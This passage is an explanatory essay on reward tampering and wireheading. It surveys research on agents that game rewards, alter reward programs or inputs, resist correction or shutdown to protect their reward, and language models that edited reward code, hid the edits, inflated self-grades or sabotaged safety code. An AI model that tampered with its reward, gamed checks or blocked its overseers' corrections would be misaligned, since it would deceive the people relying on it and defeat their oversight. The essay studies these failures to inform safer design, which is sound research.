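A mis-defined or ungrounded term can mislead the care-home system even if the system never touches the equipment that computes its reward. A more capable system might interfere with that equipment. If it can write to the computer that stores the reward, it can enter a 1 every minute without changing anything for the residents.

This is machine wireheading, in which a system takes over the narrow measurement channel its designer built to track the intended goal and stops pursuing the goal itself. The system can do this by writing to its own file, without doing anything to the residents. The name comes from the electrode experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Human wireheading is a different failure. If the system put electrodes in the residents' brains to keep them smiling, its cameras, classifier and stored file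 would all work as designed, and the mistake would lie in a definition of happiness that counts such smiles.

### Gaming and tampering

Everitt and colleagues use the term reward tampering for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. They distinguish it from gaming, and they divide it into two kinds:

- **Reward gaming:** the agent gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function, but leaves the reward process as it is.
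- **Reward function tampering:** the agent changes the program that computes the reward, the program's output, or the feedback that trains it.
- **Input tampering:** the agent changes the information that reaches the reward function, so that the function works from a false picture of the world.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) mentions a well-known case of gaming, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle one spot and collect points without finishing the race. The program earned these points under the game's existing scoring rules. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run any code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score, which would be reward function tampering. A self-driving car that exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to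 appear to be at its destination would be tampering with its inputs.

In the care home, the differences look like this:

| What the system does | Kind of failure | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tells weak jokes that get polite laughs | Reward gaming | Nothing in the reward process |
| Hangs a photograph of smiling faces in front of a camera | Input tampering | What the classifier receives |
| Rewrites the averaging program so that it always returns 1 | Reward function tampering | How the reward is computed |
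| Gives residents a drug that keeps them smiling | Human wireheading | The residents |

Both kinds of tampering are defined relative to what the designer assumed, for instance that the system would not edit the averaging program. Everitt and colleagues call such assumptions intended conditions, and an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of them fail. For inputs, the designer has a range of acceptable changes in mind. A robot may change what its camera shows by turning its head, but covering the lens falls outside the range. Nobody could therefore identify tampering from a record of states, actions and rewards alone. The boundary between tampering and gaming isn't perfectly sharp, since Everitt and colleagues also describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which false information makes an intact program give the wrong result.

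### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) examines what several kinds of very capable agent would do if they could control their own inputs. Everything the agent observes passes through a "delusion box" between it and the rest of the world. At first the box changes nothing, but with each action the agent can also send it a program for altering the observations.

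The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable world that fits its experience. The first is a reinforcement learner, which receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace that reward with 1.

The case for using the box depends on how sure the agent is that the box exists. Suppose the agent gives this a probability of P and expects an average reward of 0.5 per step without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × 0.5 + (1 − P) × 1, which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better when P is above two-thirds. In general, the threshold is 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward without the box. An agent that already earns 0.9 without the box would have to be about 91% sure. Ring and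 Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to pass its threshold.

The second agent seeks a goal, such as reaching a certain place, and judges from its observations whether it has succeeded. Each extra step halves the value of success. If the real journey takes ten steps and the box can produce convincing observations in two, the agent should use the box as soon as it thinks the chance that the box exists is more than 1 in 256. The third agent is rewarded for predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to show something monotonous.

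Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, mostly leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau define its goal as ruling out as many possible worlds as it can, and it can rule out very few by looking at what it told the box to show. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. But it would manage a care home poorly, because the residents' happiness would matter to it only as a fact to discover.

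Like a human drug user, the reinforcement learner tampers with its own reward, but it needs to replace only the reward and can go on observing everything else. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that makes the box output a reward of 0 forever. The original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step until its program is replaced, and nothing afterwards, so maximising reward becomes the same task as surviving. The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly argues that an agent planning to tamper with its reward would have strong reasons to prevent people from turning it off, and to hide its plans until it was safe. For example, a care-home system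 that had filled its file with 1s would still have reason to stop a technician from restoring the old program.

Ring and Orseau call these informal arguments rather than theorems. The survival result covers a special case and assumes the agent already knows exactly how its world works. The arguments concern agents that choose actions by predicting the reward they will observe, which a trained program may or may not do.

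### Tampering in simulations

Majha and colleagues simulated a limited version of AIXI on small grids, where it searched for a tile that dispensed rewards. They added a blue tile that replaced one part of the reward process when the agent stepped on it. The part differed across four versions: the reward, the reward function, the observations, or the function that produces the observations. Agents that could plan far enough ahead consistently went to the blue tile, while weaker planners sometimes did not. In one version, the tile raised the reward to about 10¹⁶, far more than the agent could earn otherwise, so a competent maximiser would be expected to go there.

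A more realistic test used agents that learned by trial and error. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples worth 1 point each, or stands on a sensor to open a door to an apple worth 10. REALab stores the reward inside this world as the distance between two blocks, whereas ordinary simulations send it straight to the learning program, where the agent can't reach it. A program moves one of the blocks to record each new reward, and the agent learns from the distance it reads. The agent can also pick up the blocks, which lets it change the recorded reward.

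An ordinary reinforcement learner ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks, which it carried off. Moving the blocks changed the reading much more than collecting an apple did. Another agent received advice about the long-term value of each action, and at each step it tried to maximise only the advice for that step. It mostly gathered apples, but when an apple brought it close to a block, it picked the block up. A third agent learned to imitate demonstrations, and it left the blocks alone even though it could have moved them to make the demonstrations easier to copy.

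The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a tampering strategy that is easy to reach and earns a high reward. It is weaker evidence about a care home where the reward program runs on a locked machine in another building. Kumar and colleagues point out that many current uses of reinforcement learning keep the reward mechanism out of the agent's reach. They expect tampering to be harder to prevent when the task itself involves the people or equipment that supply the feedback. The care-home system talks with residents and staff all day, so it couldn't do its job without affecting some of the sources of its reward.

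Some newer systems improve themselves by rewriting the code around them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that tampering is a different kind of problem for these systems, because later versions inherit the altered code. A cheat that would have spoiled only one task in an earlier system can become part of the system itself, and other cheats can build on it.

### Why an agent would tamper

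Everitt and colleagues turned this into a formal model. S(t) is the state of the world at time t, and Θ (the Greek letter theta) stands for the settings that determine how a reward function scores a state. The model has two rewards:

observed reward = R(S(t); Θ(t))

intended reward = R(S(t); Θ*)

Θ(t) describes the reward function running at time t, and Θ* describes the one the designer wants. Both functions score the same state, but the agent receives only the reward from the first. The running function can change from one step to the next because a person updates it or the agent interferes with it.

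An action can therefore raise the next reward by two routes:

action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

The designer wants the agent to raise its reward by improving the state of the world, for example by helping a resident enjoy a concert. The agent may also be able to raise its reward by changing the reward function, without improving anything. An agent has an instrumental goal, in the sense used here, when it can cause an event that increases its observed reward. Whenever the agent can raise its reward by changing the reward function, doing so may be an instrumental goal.

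The routes come from a causal influence diagram, a drawing with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions through the reward function to the reward, the agent can't gain by changing the function. If there is such a chain, the agent may still have nothing to gain, because the chain shows only that an influence is possible. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum score gains nothing by changing the function, even though it has the second route.

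### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The reward now depends on two settings, one for each kind of object:

R(t) = Θ_diamond × diamonds in the goal area + Θ_rock × rocks in the goal area

The designer wants diamonds, so the right settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the agent starts with these settings reversed. Each setting has its own control tile on the grid, and stepping on that tile flips the setting between +1 and −1. Another tile represents the user, who corrects both settings if the agent walks over it. The designer assumes that the agent won't walk around the user or step on the two control tiles.

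A standard reinforcement learner breaks both assumptions. It walks around the user and steps once on the diamond tile, so that both settings are +1. It then collects everything.

Everitt and colleagues compare a standard agent with one based on an idea from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed programs that could rewrite any part of themselves. The second agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the result with its current reward function, even if that function would have changed by then. At time k, it adds up R(S(t); Θ(k)) over future steps t, where S is the state and Θ is the reward function's parameters. A standard agent adds up R(S(t); Θ(t)), using the parameters that would be in place at each step.

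Suppose the care-home system has two options for the afternoon. It could organise a concert, after which it expects an average happiness score of 0.7. Or it could do nothing for the residents, whose average would stay at 0.6, and rewrite the program so that it always returns 1. A standard agent compares 0.7 with 1 and rewrites the program. An agent that uses its current reward function scores both plans with the unmodified program, so it compares 0.7 with 0.6 and organises the concert.

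The agent's reward function may still change later, and its later actions will then follow the new function. One version of the agent takes this into account when it plans. In the grid, it predicts that meeting the user would make it start collecting diamonds, which its current function counts as a loss. It therefore avoids the user and both control tiles, keeps its original settings, and gathers rocks. This agent has no incentive to tamper for a higher reward, but it prevents the user from correcting its wrong reward function.

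The other version ignores such changes and plans as if it would keep following its current reward function for the rest of the episode. It sets off to collect rocks and walks over the user's tile, which is on the direct route. The user then corrects the settings, and the agent makes a new plan and collects diamonds, as the designer intended.

The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, the final rewards per step are:

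| Agent | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current function and plans for later changes | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current function and ignores later changes | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent with the lowest observed reward is the only one that does what the designer wants, but its success depends partly on the layout of the grid. It has no reason to avoid the user or look for them, so if the user stood in a distant corner, the agent would collect rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that would seek the user out because they treat corrections as evidence about what the user wants.

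### Assumptions behind the results

The results for both versions depend on two assumptions. The first is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. This assumption would fail in the care home if the manager read the program and gave the system more authority when she liked it. The system could then gain by changing the program to impress her. The second is that the reward function scores only the state of the world, not which reward function is running. A program that added reward for having a newer version installed would give the agent a reason to install one.

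The version that plans for later changes needs a third assumption, that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function just to see how the user reacts. With all three assumptions, its only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. With the first two, the version that ignores later changes has no reason to influence the function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings won't fully satisfy these assumptions, and suggest using them to judge each case.

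Hibbard, who had proposed the original happiness reward, gave a related proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent will not replace its own goals if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its present standards. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program. In a care home, the staff and the software supplier can do both, so the proof doesn't settle how the system would treat them.

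Suppose the care home's manager discovers that the classifier counts polite smiles and schedules a correction for Monday. A system that evaluates plans with its current reward function, and accounts for later changes to that function, would expect to stop prompting polite smiles after Monday. Its current function scores that as a loss, so the system has an incentive to delay the correction or persuade her that the classifier is fine. A system that ignores later changes would let her install the correction and then pursue the new score.

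Because of that indifference, the second system has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, and it might delete the program while clearing disk space. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Everitt and others that found this risk in agents that ignore the effects of changing themselves. The system might also waste most of the month's budget on comedians before a correction that it could have foreseen. Which version is better depends on whether the designer worries more about damage to the reward function or about being unable to correct it. The first attempt at a reward based on happiness is likely to be wrong, so being able to correct it seems much more valuable than protecting it from damage.

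A designer may make this choice without realising it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that it can follow from the learning method. Q-learning estimates the value of the best next action, even if the agent will take a different one, so it may ignore later changes. Some forms of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

### Fake diamonds

An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function can still feed that function misleading inputs. The care home's program averages scores that come from camera images. If the system predicts that taping a photograph over the lens will produce images of smiling faces, it has a reason to do so, because the current program will score those images highly.

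Everitt and colleagues show this with another grid, in which the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures stuck to a camera lens. If it tries to add a fifth, all of them disappear. The agent can get the most reward without moving a real diamond, by stepping on the fake-diamond tile until diamonds fill its view and then going to the goal area.

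In the formal model, the reward now depends on an observation O(t) instead of the state itself, and a further setting determines how the state produces the observation. The new route to a high reward is:

action → how the world appears → observation → reward

An agent that navigates by the same observations that determine its reward has a reason not to tamper with them, because with four fake diamonds on its lens it can't see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the reward function has its own sensor. A designer might install separate cameras for the happiness score because they seem more independent, but the system could then cover those cameras and still see everything it needs for its other work.

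One solution is to give the reward function the whole history of the agent's actions and observations, so that it can detect a visit to the fake-diamond tile. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function of this kind can always prevent input tampering if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. In their grid, it could reward the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. But a designer who can write down the right actions hardly needs a reward function, and in the care home she would have to specify what the system should do all day in every situation. A less extreme version may still help, in which the program that computes the reward receives a log of the system's commands and withholds the reward when the system moves or covers a camera.

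### Rewarding beliefs about the world

Hibbard's own remedy was to base the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He gave the example of his dogs, whose happiness mattered to him. He couldn't see them as he wrote, so he relied on his belief that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. If he watched a film that evening, he would see and hear things that weren't happening, but he would know it was a film and wouldn't change his mind about the dogs.

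An agent built this way first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations. For each possible history of hidden states, it works out how probable that history is, given everything it has seen and done, and how good it would be. The reward is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities:

reward = Σ P(hidden history, given what the agent has seen and done) × value(hidden history)

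The agent's own actions count as evidence. If it has taped a photograph over the lens, its model includes the tape.

In one of Hibbard's two small examples, an agent watches a switch that is on or off and takes a new position at random every four steps. The agent scores 1 each time its previous action matches the switch. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its observations, but its score depends on its beliefs about the switch itself. Once it stops watching the switch, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone. If its score depended on its observations instead, it could make them match its action every time and score 1.

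Hibbard presented these examples as illustrations, not as a proof about agents in general. They also favour his conclusion, because the agent is rewarded for tracking something unpredictable and starts losing reward as soon as it cuts off its own observations. He noted that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep observing.

The remedy seems to work in the care home for a simpler reason. Suppose the system thinks there is a 60% chance that a resident is happy. If it covered the lens with a picture of her smiling, its estimate would stay at 60%, because it would know it had put the picture there. If it arranged a visit from her daughter, it would expect the chance to rise to 80%, so the visit is better by the system's own beliefs.

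Majha and colleagues objected that such an agent might tamper with its beliefs instead. If the system stores its estimate of the residents' happiness in memory, it could overwrite that estimate with 100%. It could also replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that treats every observation as evidence that the residents are happy. They listed both as further points where an agent could corrupt its reward, but simulated neither. They thought it unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability would have any incentive to do this.

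Whether a system has reason to tamper with its own estimate of residents' happiness depends on how it scores plans. If it scores a plan by what it expects to believe tomorrow, writing "100% happy" into its memory scores very well. If it uses its current model to predict how happy the residents will be, the same plan gains nothing, because they will be no happier. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent of the second kind has no incentive to influence its future model, provided that it ignores the effect of later changes to the model, its reward function stays fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the agent plans for later changes, it may try to keep its present model and so resist retraining that would improve its understanding of the residents.

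### Reading the beliefs

A reward based on beliefs also needs a program that can read them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If a designer wrote the reward function for the first model and the agent then switched to the second, the function would reward the opposite of what she wanted, even though nothing in the world had changed.

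Beliefs that consist of two numbers are easy to check, but those of a care-home system might consist of many thousands of numbers inside a neural network. The reward function would have to identify which of them represent "the residents are happy". If it misinterpreted some patterns, the system could earn a high reward by acting in ways that gave it the beliefs the function overrated. For instance, it might fill the day room with recorded laughter because the function treated the belief "there is laughter in the day room" as "the residents are happy". The system would know that it was playing a recording, and the cameras and the reward program would be intact. Everitt and colleagues see one advantage here, which is that the link between the world and the system's beliefs is stable as long as the system leaves its model alone, so people can at least hope to learn to read those beliefs.

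Hibbard's version faces the grounding problem in another form. His reward function begins as a specification, perhaps a description or a set of pictures, which a program must match to something in the agent's learned model. He thought a designer could specify human happiness this way, but acknowledged that a specification might match nothing in the model, or more than one thing.

The system's beliefs also have to be accurate. Hibbard (2013) replied in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of large errors, but a system can be wrong about people's feelings for years without any such accident. Representing things that could never show up in observations doesn't help a model predict them. If a resident hides her loneliness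 so well that no camera or microphone picks up a sign of it, the system's beliefs may leave it out, and then a reward based on them will too.

### A tamper-proof system with a bad reward

A designer could combine these remedies in a system that bases its reward on beliefs, scores every plan with its current model and reward function, and ignores later changes to either. Everitt and colleagues conclude that under reasonable assumptions such a system would have no motive to tamper with its reward function or its inputs. This should hold however capable the system becomes, which is the main advantage over locks and encryption that a sufficiently capable agent might get around. Their 2021 paper describes these remedies as design principles that researchers still had to turn into practical learning algorithms.

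As Everitt and colleagues say, the principles don't help the designer choose a good reward function. If the care home's reward counts polite smiles, the system will leave the cameras and the stored file alone and become very good at producing polite smiles. If the reward counts pleasure, the system will look for the drug that most increases the residents' actual pleasure. In this respect, a system with no incentive to tamper may be more dangerous than one that tampers. A system that wrote 1s into its own file would neglect the residents, but it would have no reason to drug them.

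## Would a trained system seek its own reward?

An agent that chooses its actions to raise its reward has an obvious motive to tamper. A care home's system may not be such an agent, because engineers train a neural network by using the reward to adjust it, not by giving it a goal directly. A network that earned high rewards by cheering up residents might have come to aim at the reward, at the residents' happiness, or at something that usually accompanied both, such as a noisy day room. It would have that motive to rewrite the stored file only if it aimed at the reward.

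### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably end up aiming at the reward. Their thought experiment avoids the difficulty of defining a good outcome by supposing a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

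The agent has to work out what its reward depends on, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen so far:

- **The distal model:** the reward equals the number on the box.
- **The proximal model:** the reward equals the number the camera sees.

To find out which model is right, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera. That refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera records.

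Armstrong's choice between happy people and videos of happy people has the same structure, but Cohen's agent can test its hypotheses with an experiment, and the result favours the one the designer doesn't want. No observation can refute the hypothesis that the designer was pleased by the sending of the reward itself.

The designer could try holding up the paper herself during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, discussed this idea in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent could still conclude that its reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button, which is a slightly more complicated hypothesis than the old one but fits all the data. Cohen thought that enough complications of this kind might lead an agent to dismiss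 the proximal model altogether, and he wanted someone to look into it.

### Six premises

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen explained one by one in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it pays for information that is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out thinking the distal model is vastly more likely than the proximal one.
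4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. Some of the actions open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents, including people, whenever it is possible to win.

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. To do very well, it must spend the early rounds guessing what earns points and testing its guesses. He argues that much useful work is like this because nobody can tell the agent in advance everything it should be trying to do.

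Whether a test is worthwhile for the agent depends heavily on its starting beliefs. Suppose the care-home system earns a reward of 0.65 a minute honestly and, if the proximal model is right, would earn 1 a minute by controlling the camera. It loses one minute's reward by testing this. If it gives the proximal model a 10% chance of being right, it expects to gain 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035 in each later minute, so it recovers the lost reward in about 19 minutes. If it gives the proximal model a one-in-a-billion chance, recovering the lost reward takes about 3,500 years.

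Cohen accepts that a chess program would be in something like the second position. "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates chess and rewards me when it records a win". But the care-home system already has to represent cameras, computers and staff to do its job, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

A system that cares only about the next few minutes also has less reason to run the test. With five minutes left, the test would take one minute and bring an expected gain of 4 × 0.035 = 0.14 over the other four, which is less than the 0.65 the system would give up by running it. Cohen is fairly comfortable with such short-sighted agents, but he warns that an agent rewarded for the next hour might try to break the clock that ends the hour.

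The last two assumptions make tampering catastrophic. Cohen's interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't overwrite a number in its own memory, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that the agent would still have to stop people from shutting it down. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter add that the agent could always use more energy to make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. They conclude that it would leave people no energy to live on.

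This conclusion requires an agent that adds up rewards over a very long future and treats even a tiny reduction in risk as worth any amount of effort. The argument that a system would tamper with its reward assumes much less. A system that expected nobody to check could cover a camera in a care home for an afternoon, even if it couldn't protect the camera from rare disasters such as asteroid strikes.

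Cohen thinks the assumptions can be avoided, and he has designed a theoretical agent that violates the one about rational planning. The agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models predicts, so it tends to avoid doing anything very new. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy this assumption unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

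### What reward does during training

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward adjusts a network by strengthening whatever computations led up to it, and is not what the trained system optimises. Suppose a person rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up.

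Later the robot learns that a button delivers the reward. It could press the button, but training has never strengthened a tendency to do so. The robot can also predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor, which would be a bad result by its current aims.

Turner disputes the common argument that training selects systems for high reward and so must eventually produce systems that seek reward. If the reward always arrived when rubbish went into the bin, Turner answers, training selected for binning rubbish just as strongly. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their goal. The host of Hear This Idea compared training to picking the best of ten puppies and breeding from it, generation after generation. The dogs end up performing very well, though none has learned that somebody was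 choosing.

Cohen gave three answers in the interview. First, an agent facing a new game has to learn what counts as success from something it observes, such as the score, and it can interfere with that observation. Second, he thought it would take tremendous evidence to show that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. Third, evolution is a poor comparison because it works only through real lives. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but a training program with a good model of the world could simulate sperm banks and correct the agent in advance.

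Cohen and Turner partly describe the same agent in different words. Cohen said that a program that "just wants to win at chess" is, in his terms, convinced that reward comes from winning. In Cohen's terms, Turner denies the third assumption, because he expects training to leave a system strongly attached to whatever it was dealing with when it was rewarded, such as rubbish or residents. In his own terms, Turner rejects the idea that the trained system chooses its actions for the sake of reward at all, an assumption that isn't on the list.

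Turner and Cohen would probably make different predictions about two versions of the care-home system. The first finishes training before installation and never receives another score. Turner's account fits this version better because it has no further rewards to investigate. The second keeps learning after installation and uses the score to find out what each new resident enjoys. It has to treat the score as information about its goal, which is the situation Cohen describes.

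Turner's argument also covers only methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly from reward, and he accepts that AIXI, the theoretical agent in Ring and Orseau's paper, would seek its reward. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked language models. They are trained on a great deal of text about rewards before they receive any, so thoughts about reward could be present early enough for reward-based training to strengthen them.

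### Judging a change before making it

Tomasik (2014) gives two reasons why wireheading might be uncommon. First, simple learners don't know how to do it. A light-seeking robot may get stuck against a bulb forever, but only by accident, and it accomplishes little else. Second, more sophisticated agents may know how but refuse, because they judge the change by their current goals.

He applies this to Nozick's experience machine, using a parent who cares about her children's happiness half as much as her own. Suppose she and her two children are each at 6 on a ten-point scale, so her total is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. In the machine she would be at 10, but her neglected children would each fall to 1, for a total of 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11. Once inside, she would believe that all three were at 10, for a total of 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. She therefore refuses the machine if she judges it by what she knows beforehand,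 but accepts it if she judges it by what she will believe afterwards.

Everitt and colleagues describe agents that score plans with their current reward function, and these agents refuse for a similar reason. Tomasik suggests that advanced systems may behave this way even if no one designs them to. He isn't confident about this, and mentions having heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves. His argument also assumes an agent whose goals already concern the outside world. Such an agent has good reason to leave its reward alone, but the argument doesn't show that training on a happiness score would produce an agent like that.

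Tomasik accepts that an advanced agent could understand where its reward comes from, but he disputes that it follows that the agent would want the reward for its own sake.

### People who refuse addictive drugs

Silver and Sutton proposed rewards built from signals such as heart rate and adjusted by user feedback. Byrnes (2025) criticises this plan in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He works on the safety of agents that learn from reward and also plan ahead. Such an agent chooses plans using its value function, a learned estimate of how good each plan would be. Its reward function corrects that estimate afterwards.

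An agent's reward function and value function can differ on anything the agent hasn't tried. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. In Byrnes's terms, their reward function would give the drug a high score, but their value function gives a low score to the plan of taking it, and the value function determines what they do. Some people change their reward function to match their value function. A person addicted to alcohol may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

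So a learner can understand exactly where reward comes from and still turn it down, which counts against the idea that every advanced learner would seek its reward. This doesn't reassure Byrnes, because an AI system could edit its designer's reward function to protect what it already values, just as the person who takes disulfiram edits her own. If the care-home system had come to value a noisy day room, it might block an update that rewarded quiet conversation. The reward function would normally correct such a value after the system acted on it. But if the system acts by editing the reward function or copying itself to another computer, the correction comes too late.

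People may also be a poor guide to how often a machine would refuse. Tomasik points out that if a drug is common enough, evolution will favour organisms that don't find it very rewarding. An artificial agent wouldn't have that history. Many people also become addicted, and those who refuse have often learned about addiction by watching others.

Byrnes expects trouble from the rewards themselves, as well as from values that drift away from them. A system rewarded for a user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for sleep could drug the user. Silver suggested on a podcast that people's signals of distress and happiness could steer such a system away from harm. Byrnes replies that the system could earn more reward by forcing people to give the right signals, or by changing the people.

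He thinks Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward doesn't solve this. He pictures it as a second learner that chooses how much weight to give each of 100 measurements. He argues that even a clever choice of weights doesn't help if every combination rewards something dangerous. He gives examples of dangerous combinations but hasn't proved that all of them are.

Designers now deal with bad rewards by watching what the system does, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work until a system can foresee the correction and plan around it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most known cases of systems exploiting their rewards have been harmless and that designers can typically fix the objective. But they argue that when a sufficiently capable system pursues a fixed goal about outcomes, the result tends to be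 catastrophe.

Byrnes's prediction is about future agents that learn mostly from reward. He excludes today's language models because they get most of their behaviour from imitating human writing. Experiments on language models therefore can't test his main claim, although he sees small but growing signs of ruthless behaviour in models trained more heavily with rewards.

### Language models that tampered

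*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward without being trained to do so. They first trained the model on a series of tasks with flawed rewards. The first tasks rewarded flattery, and later ones rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model a new task in which it could edit the program that computed its reward. It edited the program in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also altered the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model without the earlier training made no such edits in 100,000 trials.

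The model edited its reward program at a rate of about 0.14%, and it is now an old model that had been through training designed to encourage cheating. Still, it had never received a reward for such edits, so it must have generalised from milder kinds of cheating. It could have learned to seek reward or to take whatever shortcut was available, and we can't tell which from the number of edits.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studied a setup in which a model could tamper with its reward just by writing a number. The paper begins with a short proof. Suppose one action is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r on average, with r below 1. Then the agent gives up at least 1 − r in expected reward with each honest step (0.35 if r is 0.65), however much it discounts the future. Tampering is therefore the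 best strategy for an agent in that position, but training might not find it.

To see whether it would, the researchers trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Training took 500 rounds and used one of three rewards:

- **Control:** the model answered, and an external score was its reward.
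- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but its reward was still the external score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model graded its own answer, and that grade was its reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries it reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. On film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

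The figures for summaries may not show overconfidence. The external score measured how many words and phrases a summary shared with a reference text, and a good summary can share few of them. A model that gave a decent summary 0.7 might just be using a more generous scale. The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade is more reliable, because both used the same external score and the same request for a grade.

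A model could cheat and still do the task. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, perhaps because answering correctly didn't prevent it from claiming a high grade.

This result fits Cohen's prediction and Turner's account equally well. The training method made any output more likely if it had earned more reward than the recent average. A grade of 1 earns more than a grade of 0.6, so training would make the model write a grade of 1 more often, even if the model did not represent that number as its reward. Researchers could learn more by changing the rules after training. For instance, they could tell the model that a different number now sets its reward and see whether it inflates that number instead.

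In a later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early so that the tests appear to have passed. They then trained it with rewards on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.

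The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The same rewards for the same actions had produced quite different systems, which supports Turner's view that reward shapes a system without simply becoming its goal. But sabotage is harmful whether or not the system does it for reward. The researchers had chosen tasks with known flaws and taught the model about cheating beforehand, so the 12% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary training has this effect.

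In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### From test scores to happiness
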